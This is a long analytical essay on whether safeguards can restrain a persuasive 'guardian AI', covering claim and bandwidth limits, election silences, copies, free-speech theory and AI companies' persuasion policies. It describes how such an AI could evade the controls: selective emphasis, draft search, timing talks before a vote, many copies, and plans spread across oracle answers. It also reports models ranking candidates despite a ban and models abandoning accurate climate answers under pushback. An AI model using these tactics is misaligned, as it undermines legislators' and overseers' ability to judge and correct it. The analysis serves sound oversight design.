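Suppose everyone agrees that closing the laboratories would prevent an expected 50,000 deaths from plague over ten years, but would delay treatments that would have saved 40,000 patients. Closure would save an expected 10,000 lives on balance. It would also sacrifice people already ill to prevent a plague that may never come, and stop thousands of scientists from doing work they value. Whether closure is worth it depends on how much weight each consideration deserves, which no experiment can measure.

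The formal methods don't cover moral questions. Zhang and colleagues restrict their model to statements whose truth or falsity some procedure could, in principle, determine. Some philosophers believe that moral claims are true or false in much the same way as other claims, and they may be right. But they have no agreed procedure for finding out which are true, so a checker would have nothing to compare the guardian's answer with. The lack of a procedure also makes it very hard to train an AI to be right about moral questions, though it is easy to train one to be convincing by asking people whether its arguments convinced them.

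People can check parts of a moral argument. They can look up its facts, ask whether its conclusion follows from its premises, and test it against other cases. For example, the guardian might point out that a legislator supports strict rules for nuclear power stations because a rare accident could kill many people, and argue that consistency requires her to support closure too. She can then examine whether the two cases are alike.

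But if they are, she only has to change one of her views. She could support closure or decide that the nuclear rules are too strict. Most people have many moral opinions that don't fit together perfectly, so the guardian could bring up the conflicts that push her towards closure and never mention the others. This is the problem of the 100 studies again, except that the evidence is her own convictions, and no independent body can list those.

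### Should the AI argue only where people can check?

A strict version of the safeguard would forbid the guardian to argue about anything people can't check. The guardian could prove that the software for screening orders has a flaw, or show that two vials differ, but it couldn't argue that the laboratories should close.

In mathematics and software, holding the guardian to arguments that people can check would come close to capping how often it could convince them of something false. But a strict rule would also keep it from warning people about the dangers they understand least, which are the ones they would most want to hear about. For example, whether an unfamiliar technique will lead to a plague depends on who might misuse it and how well they would succeed, and people can't check either in advance.

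The rule would also leave the guardian an obvious way to influence people through its choice of what to prove. It could publish a proof of a real flaw in some laboratory's software every week for a year. Every proof would pass the check, and people would rightly come to trust the guardian on software. Meanwhile, they would hear much less about the benefits of the laboratories' research, which are harder to prove. Support for closure would probably rise even if the guardian never argued for it.

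A more workable version would restrict the guardian's claims instead of its subjects. The guardian could talk about closure, but an independent checker would have to approve each factual claim first, and listeners would choose at random which studies it discussed. It could give a probability for something nobody can check, such as the risk of misuse, but could not argue for that number. It would also have to leave value judgements to others, so it could report that closure would save 50,000 people and lead to 40,000 other deaths, but not that this made closure right.

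That would remove most false claims and some of the guardian's freedom to be selective. The guardian would then influence the decision mainly by choosing which consequences to estimate. For example, a report on deaths that left out lost jobs would favour closure even if every figure were correct. A legislature could limit this influence by listing the consequences it cares about before the guardian reports, but it would have to rely on the guardian for any that nobody else had thought of.

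## Do limits on how much and how often the AI speaks work?

A guardian AI could make claims faster than anyone could check them, as the AIs did in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Another safeguard would limit how much the guardian may say about the gene-synthesis laboratories, however good its arguments are. People could enforce this limit by counting, without having to decide whether an argument was fair.

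They could count several different things, and each limit leaves the guardian a way to adapt:

| What the rule limits | Example | What the guardian could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 50 words a reply | Send more replies, or choose better words |
| Speed | 90 seconds before each reply | Hold a million slow conversations at once |
| Frequency of contact | One conversation per person per year | Hold it the day before a vote |
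| Total audience | 1,000 people a year | Pick the 1,000 who matter most |
| Bits of information | One answer from a list of 32 | Decide a question on which everything depends |

### An AI slowed to human speed

Hackenburg and colleagues tested limits on length and speed together. The elite debaters in their first study wrote about 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half over each. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second. To match the debaters, the researchers gave some of the AIs in the next study an average delay of 92 seconds and a target length for each message. The models followed the length instruction only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the target every day until the average was close to the debaters' (55 words).

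With limits on how much and how often it spoke, the AI's estimated lead over coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. The limits reduced the AI's influence by about 30 per cent, but it still moved people by nearly 10 points on the 100-point scale, as far as champion debaters did after about 16 hours of paid preparation.

The loss probably came from the AI making fewer claims, because the number per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of the slowed-down AI's arguments and of how much they learned from it each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how understood they felt fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89 per cent of the variation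 in persuasiveness.

On a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the number of claims goes with roughly the same gain. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings and added 4.2 points, or 2.6 points per doubling. If this pattern holds, a regulator who wanted to remove another 2.6 points would have to halve the number of claims from 12 to six.

The AI also adapted to the word limit by using fewer words per claim, about 30 instead of about 50. It wrote about 1,900 words in an ordinary conversation and about 350 in a slowed-down one, so its words fell by more than 80 per cent but its claims by only two-thirds. Limiting claims instead of words would prevent this, though the guardian could then put more into each claim.

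This experiment doesn't show how much the delay mattered, because the researchers imposed both limits at once. A pause might give people time to think of objections. But the AI's effects faded no faster than those of human persuaders, which suggests that it didn't persuade people mainly by rushing them.

### Could a better persuader recover the loss?

The coached debaters made only about five claims per conversation but were as persuasive as the slowed-down AI, which made 12. Something other than the number of claims must have helped them, perhaps choosing better points. An AI that combined its supply of facts with whatever the debaters did well would presumably be more persuasive within the same word limit.

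*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* gives more direct evidence. In one experiment, open-source models drafted at least 12 versions of each reply, and a second model picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This made the conversations 2.3 points more persuasive while adding only about one claim. The researchers estimated that each claim added about 0.3 points, so roughly 2 points of the gain came from something else. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, possibly because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

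A guardian could choose from far more than 12 drafts. If the persuasiveness of drafts follows a bell curve, the best of 12 is on average about 1.6 standard deviations better than a typical draft, and the best of a million is about 4.9 better. If the guardian could still pick well among such unusual drafts, a gain of 2 points from 12 drafts would become a gain of 6 from a million, which is more than the 4.2 points the limits removed. Real drafts may not vary that much, and there may be a limit to how far a short message can move people. But a word limit does not stop the guardian from searching through more drafts, because the hearer sees only the chosen one.

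Limiting an AI's claims may also do little to limit its effect on what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the effects of AI conversations on support for a petition and their effects on signing it. Telling the models to use information changed attitudes more than other instructions did, but not behaviour. A guardian that wants legislators to vote for closure needs them to act, so a limit on claims might not reduce its most useful kind of influence.

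### An AI that can give only 32 answers

A word limit does cap persuasion in principle, because the number of possible 55-word replies is finite and one of them must be the most persuasive. But nobody could read them all to find out how much that one would sway a legislator. Even at 5 bits a word (a bit is the information in one answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question), 55 words carry 275 bits, which allows 2²⁷⁵ different replies, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

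Armstrong and O'Rourke, who also designed the counterfactual oracle, proposed a much tighter limit. Their low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list of answers that people have vetted in advance. With *b* bits it can choose among 2ᵇ answers, so one bit allows a yes or no and five bits allow 32 answers. People can read all 32 and consider what would happen if the oracle gave each one.

For example, inspectors could give the AI a list of 32 laboratories and ask which one most needs a visit. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a way to reward answers to such questions, using the example of research grants. The funder pays for the project the AI picks and for another picked at random, then rewards the AI according to how much better its choice turned out. Inspectors could likewise visit the laboratory the AI picks and a random one, then compare the faults they find.

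People would again have to avoid asking the AI questions whose answers can come true because the AI gave them. For example, inspectors could ask which laboratory has the most faults, but not which is most likely to go bankrupt.

The limit on bits holds however intelligent the AI is, and a little arithmetic shows what it bounds. Suppose someone secretly replaced the oracle's answers with random picks from the list, and some outcome then followed with probability *q*. That probability is an average over all 2ᵇ answers, so even if the oracle always gave the answer that best served its purpose:

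probability of the outcome ≤ 2ᵇ × *q*

If random answers would lead to a strange outcome one time in a million, an oracle limited to five bits could raise that to at most 32 times in a million. The limit therefore protects well against an AI pursuing an outcome that nobody put on the list.

A limit on the number of possible answers gives no protection when the dangerous outcome is one of them. Suppose one of the 32 answers is "close every laboratory", and the legislature would do whatever the oracle said. Random answers would lead to closure one time in 32, but by choosing its answer the oracle can raise that chance 32-fold, to certainty. A single bit would be enough if the question were whether to close the laboratories. The number of bits limits how many outcomes the AI can choose between, but the people who write the question determine how much the choice matters.

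Vetted answers can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose one oracle picks from a list of 32 laboratories, and another picks from a list of 32 maintenance jobs, including switching off a freezer. People have checked both lists and found nothing alarming. But together the two answers form one of 1,024 (32 × 32) possible instructions, which nobody has checked, and one of those instructions might be to switch off the only freezer that holds live plague samples.

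Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to score the first answer, give the reward and shut the oracle down before asking the next question. The oracle must also pursue only the reward for its current answer, or it could spread a plan across several answers. A guardian AI doesn't meet this condition, because its mandate to prevent catastrophes never ends. If it gave one five-bit answer a day, it could spread a plan across 1,825 bits a year.

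Such a guardian also couldn't give reasons for its concerns. It could name the laboratory that worried it, but people would have no reasoning to check and could only decide whether to trust the guardian.

### How long does persuasion last?

Limits on how often the AI speaks make sense only if persuasion wears off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants from their attitude experiments for their views again, a median of ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

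An AI that could speak to each person only once would therefore lose most of its influence within a year. If it could speak to the same person again, its influence would depend on how the effects of the conversations add up, which Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research. The simplest assumption is that each conversation adds the same number of points and that the total fades at a constant rate.

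1. To fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 in ten months, an effect must keep about 83 per cent of its size each month.
2. After a year, only about 10 per cent is left. With one conversation a year, the total just after each conversation settles at 12.9 + 1.3 + 0.1 + …, or about 14 points.
3. With one conversation a month, much more is left over each time, and the total builds towards 74 points.

In general, if one conversation moves people by *E* points, a share *r* of the effect survives each month, and *m* months pass between conversations:

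peak = *E* / (1 − *rᵐ*)

These figures are not very reliable. The formula gives nearly 300 points for weekly contact on a 100-point scale, so the effects cannot keep adding up. The ten-month figure also has a wide confidence interval, from 0.4 to 3.3 points, which puts the peak for monthly contact anywhere from 44 to just over 100 points.

The rate of fading is probably not constant either. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that only 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, whereas a constant rate would leave 83 per cent. But monthly contact would still build towards 62 points if an effect fell to 39 per cent in the first month and then faded slowly enough to reach the ten-month figure, because the part that survives the first month lasts a long time.

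The assumption that effects add up has much weaker support. In the field experiment on covert persuasion by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, the people whose earlier chats offered the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered the fewest, but the effect on them was no larger. The weekly surveys also didn't show attitudes shifting further over time. The persuasive remarks were brief, though, and a series of full conversations might have a different effect. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found diminishing returns within single long conversations, where people became less likely to change their position as the exchange went on and had mostly settled by the 21st turn.

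At the other extreme, a new conversation might only restore what had faded since the last one. With constant fading, the two assumptions give:

| Contact | Peak if effects add up | Range if each conversation only renews the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 14 points | 1.3 to 12.9 points |
| Monthly | 74 points | 10.7 to 12.9 points |
| Weekly | Off the scale | 12.3 to 12.9 points |

Limiting the guardian to one conversation a year helps under either assumption, because it prevents any build-up and leaves people mostly free of the guardian's influence for long periods. But the peak still rises with the guardian's skill, because the formula still includes *E*, the effect of a single conversation. A guardian that could choose the date would also hold its conversation just before the vote.

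### Silence before a vote

Many countries already restrict persuasion just before an election. Spain bans campaigning on the day before, called the reflection day, and Indonesia bans it for three days. Breaking the silence before Serbia's parliamentary election of 25 October 2026 carried fines of up to 600,000 dinars, according to Fakti.bg's *Decisive vote! Election silence in Serbia begins at midnight*.

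Brazil has written rules of this kind for AI. Richter (2026) reports in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* that the country's electoral court banned social media posts with altered images or voices of candidates from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. The court also forbade AI providers to suggest candidates, even to users who asked. The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) describes tests a few weeks later in which ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all ranked the candidates despite the rule, which set no specific penalty.

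Little persuasion would wear off during a three-day silence. If effects fade at the constant rate in the illustration, a 12.9-point shift would still be 12.7 points on the day of the vote. Even if effects lose 61 per cent in the first month, about 91 per cent would remain after three days. To halve the guardian's influence, the silence would have to last between three weeks and three and a half months, depending on the rate. The effects of brief remarks may fade sooner. In the covert persuasion experiment, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose chats had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those with one in the previous seven days. But the researchers warn against treating this comparison as causal.

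A short silence before a vote is better justified because it prevents claims that nobody has time to answer. If the guardian announced a frightening accident on the morning of the vote, the opposing advocate could not investigate it by the afternoon, but might be able to with three days' notice.

The rule would need to define clearly what the guardian may not say, which can be difficult. In Slovenia, a court convicted someone for writing "Great interview! Worth reading!" on Facebook during an election silence, and the Supreme Court reversed the judgment in 2016 because not every opinion is propaganda. The rule could avoid this problem by banning the guardian from discussing the subject at all, except to warn of immediate danger.

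### Time to reconsider

Consumer law deals with persuasive sellers differently, by letting people undo a decision. In the United States, buyers have three business days to cancel many purchases from door-to-door sellers. In the European Union, they have 14 days to withdraw from most contracts they make online or on the doorstep. These rules give buyers time to reconsider after the seller has gone, without limiting how persuasive the seller can be.

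A legislature could adopt the same idea by voting on closure twice, three months apart, with the guardian silent in between. Under the two patterns of fading above, between 31 and 56 per cent of the original effect of the guardian's argument would remain by the second vote. The opposing advocate would also have three months to find mistakes. The second vote should be compulsory, because a right to cancel helps only people who use it. The laboratories should stay open until then, since a legislature can't easily reverse a closure once the scientists have left.

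The delay weakens true arguments as well as false ones, because people forget both. Legislators could reread the guardian's case before the second vote, which would help them check it but would also renew its effect. A legislature would also need a faster procedure for dangers that require action within three months. The guardian could abuse this procedure in the same way as an emergency exception to an ask-only rule.

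### One persuader with many voices

All these limits assume that people can tell who is speaking. If each AI may hold one conversation a year with each person, a guardian that runs 365 copies of itself can talk to everybody every day without any copy breaking the rule. Delays fail for the same reason. A 92-second delay per reply restricts a human canvasser, who can talk to only one person at a time, but a guardian can hold as many slow conversations at once as its computers can run.

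The same words can also be more persuasive when several copies of an AI present them. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024), 94 people discussed social issues with one, three or five AI agents, with the same content in every condition. When the agents disagreed with participants, several agents shifted opinions further than one did, and participants felt more pressure to go along with the group. Five agents did no better than three, and some people who faced five moved further away from the agents' position. A limit on total words would not prevent this effect, because adding agents didn't require adding content.

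The participants in that experiment at least knew they were talking to a group of AIs. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn that a single operator could run thousands of AI personas that pass for unconnected citizens and make a fringe view look like the majority's. Older detection methods flag accounts that behave suspiciously alike, but each of these personas could write in its own style and post at its own times. Running many accounts doesn't guarantee an audience, though. Schroeder and colleagues note that when a Russian organisation ran a network of Twitter accounts during the 2016 American election, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. People ran those accounts by hand, which limited how well the accounts could adapt.

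One response is to ban automated amplification altogether. Brazil prohibits using chatbots or bots to boost election content, even if the content is true, according to its electoral court's bulletin, *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (TSE, 2026). Officials then don't have to judge what each message says, but they still have to find the bots.

Another option is to limit how much each person hears instead of how much each speaker says. A legislator might receive at most 1,000 words a month about the laboratories from the guardian, all its copies and any AI working on its behalf. The guardian would then gain nothing by adding copies, provided that every copy identified itself and somebody kept a count for each legislator. That seems manageable for 100 legislators, but for a whole population it would require a record of what everyone reads and a way to tell people from machines.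 Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people have no formal identification, and that someone can hijack an account after its owner has proved they are human.

The total audience is simpler to count, and limiting it would cap the AI's direct influence, as an ask-only rule would if few people asked. But the people the AI addresses can pass its arguments on. If the limit were 1,000 people and each of them repeated the AI's best argument to ten others, who each repeated it to ten more, it would reach 111,000 people. Most would hear a clumsier version, but it would still be the argument the AI had picked.

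## Is it right to restrict an AI whose arguments are true?

Each of the six safeguards would sometimes keep people from hearing, or believing, something true. If the gene-synthesis laboratories really must close, a guardian AI that has to wait for a question or fit its case into 1,000 words may fail to convince the legislature in time, and people may die of plague. A government that put these limits on a human scientist with the same warning would look foolish and oppressive.

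Honest argument is the easiest kind of influence to defend. El-Sayed and colleagues cite a standard view in medical ethics that rational persuasion is always permissible, because it respects a person's capacity to reason. They accept that rational persuasion can still do harm. For example, someone might give a parent good reasons to serve a nutritious meal to a child who turns out to be allergic to it.

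The philosophers John Stuart Mill and T. M. Scanlon provide the best case against the safeguards. Their arguments count heavily against rules that deny people information they want, but much less against rules that give them more information. Whether the benefits of hearing a guardian outweigh the risks depends largely on whether people can tell a truthful guardian from an unreliable one.

### Mill on silencing an opinion

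In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that an unpopular opinion may be true, and that people who suppress it because they are sure it is false assume they can't be mistaken. The opinion may also be partly true and supply something the accepted view lacks. Even a false opinion is useful, because people who never have to defend the truth come to hold it as "dead dogma" and have little idea what it means or why anyone should believe it. C. L. Ten, on The Victorian Web, points out that at this stage of the argument Mill is defending rational belief as well as true belief. Without open discussion, fallible people have no good grounds for thinking they are right, even when they are.

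A legislature that silenced the guardian because it was sure the laboratories were safe would be making the mistake Mill described. But the six safeguards don't assume that the guardian is wrong, and they apply equally if it argues for keeping the laboratories open. Mill's reasoning also supports some of them. If the guardian won every argument, nobody would be left to challenge it, and people would hold its true opinions as what Mill called "dead dogma". Mill also wanted people to hear opposing arguments from someone who believes them, which is a reason to look for sincere opposing advocates.

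Mill also thought that speech should have limits. He would let a newspaper claim that corn dealers starve the poor, but would not let an agitator say so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Riley (2005), in *J. S. Mill's doctrine of freedom of expression*, compares Mill's position to a policy of free trade: society should generally leave speech alone, but may step in when a speaker would severely damage others.

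### Scanlon's Millian principle

Scanlon proposed a stricter rule in *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972). Under what he called the Millian principle, a government can't justify a legal restriction on speech by pointing to either of these harms:

- Hearers come to believe something false.
- Hearers do something harmful because the speaker convinced them that it was worth doing.

Suppose the guardian convinces a legislature to close the laboratories, and patients die because research on their treatments stops. The legislators acted on their own judgement, so under the principle these deaths can't justify restricting what the guardian told them. This holds whether or not the guardian's argument was sound.

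According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Scanlon would let the state punish someone for using orders, threats or bribes to get a person to do something, or for giving them new means to do it, but not for persuading or enlightening them. Scanlon imagined a misanthrope who discovers how to make nerve gas in a kitchen, and thought the state could stop him from handing out the recipe. It could presumably also stop a guardian from publishing instructions for making a plague.

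Scanlon derived the principle from the limits of legitimate government, arguing that a state may have only the powers its citizens could accept while still regarding themselves as equal, autonomous and rational. An autonomous person, in his sense, decides for herself what to believe and how to weigh competing reasons for action. She may rely on an expert, but she needs her own grounds for trusting him and must remain willing to consider evidence that he is wrong. She could not authorise the state to protect her from false beliefs, because she would then have to accept its judgement about which beliefs are false.

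Scanlon himself came to think this went too far. In *Freedom of Expression and Categories of Expression* (1979), he recognised that the principle would rule out some reasonable laws, such as those protecting people from deceptive advertising. He stopped treating autonomy as a fixed limit on what could justify a restriction and began treating the ability to make up one's mind under good conditions as an interest to weigh against others. Speech can damage that interest, as subliminal advertising does by influencing people without giving them any reasons to consider.

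The later view suits a guardian AI better. The 1972 argument depends on listeners being able to weigh what a speaker tells them. If an AI can convince a legislator 99 per cent of the time when its claim is true and 95 per cent of the time when it is false, her judgement has very little effect on the result, so restricting that AI does not seem to insult her autonomy. But the objection still applies to restrictions on a guardian whose arguments she can assess.

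### A speaker without rights

Scanlon's *Comment on Shiffrin's Thinker-Based Approach to Freedom of Speech* (2011) observes that even supporters of free speech disagree about which values it protects. His 1979 article distinguished the interests of people who want to speak, people who want to hear them, and bystanders who are affected by the results. If a guardian AI has no right to speak, only the first set of interests disappears. A legislator may still want to know what the AI thinks, and patients waiting for new treatments still have an interest in what she decides.

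American law already protects listeners in their own right. A 1962 statute required the post office to hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it burdened the addressees' rights, regardless of what rights the foreign senders had. A rule that a guardian AI may offer arguments only when asked would work much like the card requirement.

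Listeners have stronger grounds to object to some safeguards than to others. An opposing advocate and a statement of the guardian's aims don't deprive a willing listener of any information. An ask-only rule requires her to ask, so she won't be warned of a danger she doesn't know to ask about. The public-only rule, the checking requirement and limits on quantity can deny her information even after she has asked for it, so they need a better justification.

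One justification is that a guardian AI is more like a government department than a pamphleteer. Mill and Scanlon were mainly defending people against those with power over them, and a guardian that can seize parcels and close laboratories has a great deal of power. Democracies often restrict official campaigning without considering the restrictions censorship. In Britain, for example, ministers and public bodies may not publish campaign material in the last 28 days before a referendum. The comparison with government seems the best answer to the Millian objection, but it justifies limiting the guardian's campaigns, not withholding facts from citizens who ask for them.

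### What people gain by listening

The best evidence that people benefit from AI persuasion comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, and GPT-4 Turbo then answered each person's reasons in a three-round conversation lasting about eight minutes. A control group discussed a neutral subject, such as cats and dogs.

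The conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about a fifth. In the original analysis, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first study and 12.3 points more in the second. The drop in the first study had not faded after two months, whereas AI's effects on policy opinions have mostly faded within months. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims from the AI true. The AI did not significantly reduce belief in conspiracies that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments, though very few participants named one.

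The journal *Science* later issued an expression of concern. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, which still showed an effect of about 20 per cent. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

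Later studies mostly support the finding that dialogues with an AI can reduce conspiracy beliefs. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that the method works even when people think the AI is human. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) reduced belief in election fraud among Republicans, most of all among the firmest believers. But *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud* reports that brief rebuttals rarely changed such beliefs.

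The benefit is smaller when little evidence exists. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested conversations within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Belief fell by only about 7 points relative to a neutral conversation. A guardian warning about an unfamiliar danger would also have few facts to draw on.

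Some safeguards might preserve most of the benefit of an AI's true arguments. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested persuasive conversations with one feature removed at a time. Telling people that the AI would try to change their minds did not substantially weaken the effect, and neither did halving the length of its replies. The effect weakened substantially only when the AI was told to argue without facts. But in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, disclosing an AI's intent halved its influence on policy opinions. Perhaps a notice gives people little reason to reject strong evidence, in which case it would reduce a truthful guardian's influence less than a misleading one's. However, the two experiments used different notices, and neither tested one on an AI arguing for something false.

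A public-only rule would probably have greater drawbacks. A single message tailored to the person worked about as well as a conversation, but in the experiments on the two shootings, a conversation reduced belief by about 6 points more than a standard list of facts did. People seem to benefit from an answer to their own reasons, and under that rule a guardian could not give them one privately.

### Two guardians

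Researchers already had good reason to think the theories in these experiments were false. Nobody would have similar grounds for rejecting a guardian's advice. One guardian might always be right, even about what people ought to do, while another might be right 95 per cent of the time and equally convincing when it is wrong.

Critics of the Millian view can first point out that speakers differ in persuasive skill. Burtell and Woodside warn that an AI able to persuade millions of people directly could change mass opinion faster than political institutions can handle. If the guardian is always right, that speed saves lives, although citizens might reasonably resent having so little influence over the outcome. The guardian that is right 95 per cent of the time would make 50 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations. With superhuman persuasive skill, it might win the argument in all 50 cases, including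 some that a mediocre speaker would lose.

Depending on one source is a problem even if the source is perfect, because people might lose access to it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) had 67 people judge whether news items were real, with and without an AI's help, over a month. The AI improved their accuracy by 21 per cent while they used it, but by the fourth week their unaided accuracy on new items had fallen by 15.3 per cent. The study was small, and boredom could explain some of the decline. If the effect is real, people who relied on a fallible AI would gradually become worse at noticing its mistakes.

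Losing diverse opinions can make a group less accurate. Suppose 101 legislators each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Their majority vote will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all defer to a guardian that is right 95 per cent of the time, the legislature will be wrong more than twice as often. Real legislators share many mistakes, so the guardian might still do better than they would. If the guardian is always right, disagreement can't improve accuracy. Mill also valued variety because different lives suit different people, but a guardian that was always right would know that and would not argue everyone into the same life.

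Reaching conclusions oneself has value even if the guardian never errs. A legislator who works out why the laboratories must close understands her decision better than one who takes the guardian's word for it. But someone who follows the guardian's reasons and accepts them has also used her own judgement, as a student does when she follows a proof. The benefit of finding the reasons unaided hardly justifies allowing a plague. With the 95 per cent guardian, independent thought has a more practical value, because it may catch the one mistake in 20.

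### Silencing a truthful adviser or freeing an unreliable one

In the earlier example, closing the laboratories would prevent 50,000 deaths from plague but lead to the deaths of 40,000 patients. Suppose a truthful guardian argues for closure when these figures are right, and an unreliable one makes the same argument when there is no danger of plague. Suppose also that people close the laboratories if and only if they hear the argument.

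| | Truthful guardian | Unreliable guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Free to argue | No avoidable loss | 40,000 avoidable deaths |
| Silenced | 10,000 avoidable deaths | No avoidable loss |

If *q* is the probability that the guardian is truthful, letting it argue is better when:

*q* × 10,000 > (1 − *q*) × 40,000

*q* must therefore be above 80 per cent, so an argument from the 95 per cent guardian would pass. But if a mistake would do more than 19 times as much harm as good advice would prevent, even 95 per cent is too low. That might be true of a proposal to give the guardian permanent new powers.

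Whether to silence the guardian depends on how well people can tell the two kinds apart. If each is equally likely, the expected loss is 5,000 lives from silencing the guardian and 20,000 from letting it argue. A test that identified either kind correctly 90 per cent of the time would cut the expected loss to 2,500, if people listened only to a guardian that passed. A test that was right 75 per cent of the time would be useless here, because a guardian that passed would have only a 75 per cent chance of being truthful.

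The larger the danger, the stronger the case for listening. If the plague would kill a million instead of 50,000, people should let the guardian argue even if there is only a 4 per cent chance that it is truthful. But the guardian might be their only source for the higher figure, and an unreliable guardian could always get a hearing by describing a big enough catastrophe.

People can't easily tell from talking to an AI whether it deserves their trust. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had an AI argue for or against conspiracy theories, trust in AI rose more among people who heard the case for them. People who already trusted AI were easier to persuade in either direction. Distrust can be just as misplaced. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that an AI correcting economic misconceptions persuaded people less when they thought it was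 biased. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* warns that if people can't tell whether an AI is trustworthy, even its true arguments may fail to give them good grounds for belief.

A track record helps, but it takes time to build. A guardian that is right 95 per cent of the time has a 36 per cent chance of getting 20 answers in a row right, and that chance falls below 5 per cent only at 59 answers. The answers in the record also have to resemble the ones that matter. Reliability can also vary with the listener. According to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026), every model in a UNESCO-backed study abandoned accurate answers about the climate when users pushed back.

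People can also act on a warning while they check it. If the 40,000 patients' deaths would be spread evenly over ten years, suspending the laboratories' work for three months would lead to about 1,000 deaths. The suspension would be worthwhile if there were at least a one-in-11 chance that the guardian was being truthful, provided that inspectors could establish the truth in that time and the scientists stayed in their jobs.

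## Could the safeguards be enforced, and would they hold together?

A legislature that adopts all six safeguards for the guardian AI must still enforce them. People must write the detailed rules, watch for breaches and amend the rules that don't work, and the guardian will argue better than any of them. It could persuade an inspector that a breach was harmless, or the legislature that the rules are no longer needed.

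No country has imposed all six safeguards on an AI. European law covers parts of them, and most of the other rules on AI persuasion come from the companies that build the systems.

### What AI companies tell their models about persuasion

OpenAI trains its models to follow its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants them to behave. An earlier version (OpenAI, 2025) forbade a model to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". Steering included selective emphasis and hiding relevant facts, so the ban would stop a guardian from showing a legislator only the ten studies that suit its agenda, even if all ten were sound.

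The same version let a model argue for a position when a user asked it to. It also had a narrow exception for emergencies, under which a model that sees someone working under unstable scaffolding should speak up unasked, but one that sees someone walk away from a lit stove should wait until there is smoke. A company that built a product on the model could still tell it to argue one side of a political question, and the product's users might not know about the instruction.

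OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them much alike, but noted some additions. Under these, a model should not get round a prohibition by delegating the work or acting indirectly, which directly addresses the nearest unblocked strategy. It should also support people's efforts to oversee, correct and shut it down. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the Spec's core values is now human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

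OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal rather than one its models should pursue autonomously. A model without such a goal has less reason to persuade anyone, but a guardian AI's mandate to protect humanity gives it one.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, permits influence only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound argument, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, it should suspect that it is manipulating them. Anthropic also worries about honest influence, because a model that talks to so many people could shift a whole society's opinions by nudging each person towards its own views.

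AI companies also keep lists of dangerous abilities that trigger extra precautions. An early version of OpenAI's list, the Preparedness Framework, included persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats, but OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves tracking for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI now addresses persuasion through its Model Spec, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that the company might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

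If a model reaches the "High" level in an ability tracked by OpenAI's framework, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. OpenAI has removed persuasion from the list of tracked abilities, so a model's persuasive skill, however great, no longer triggers this requirement.

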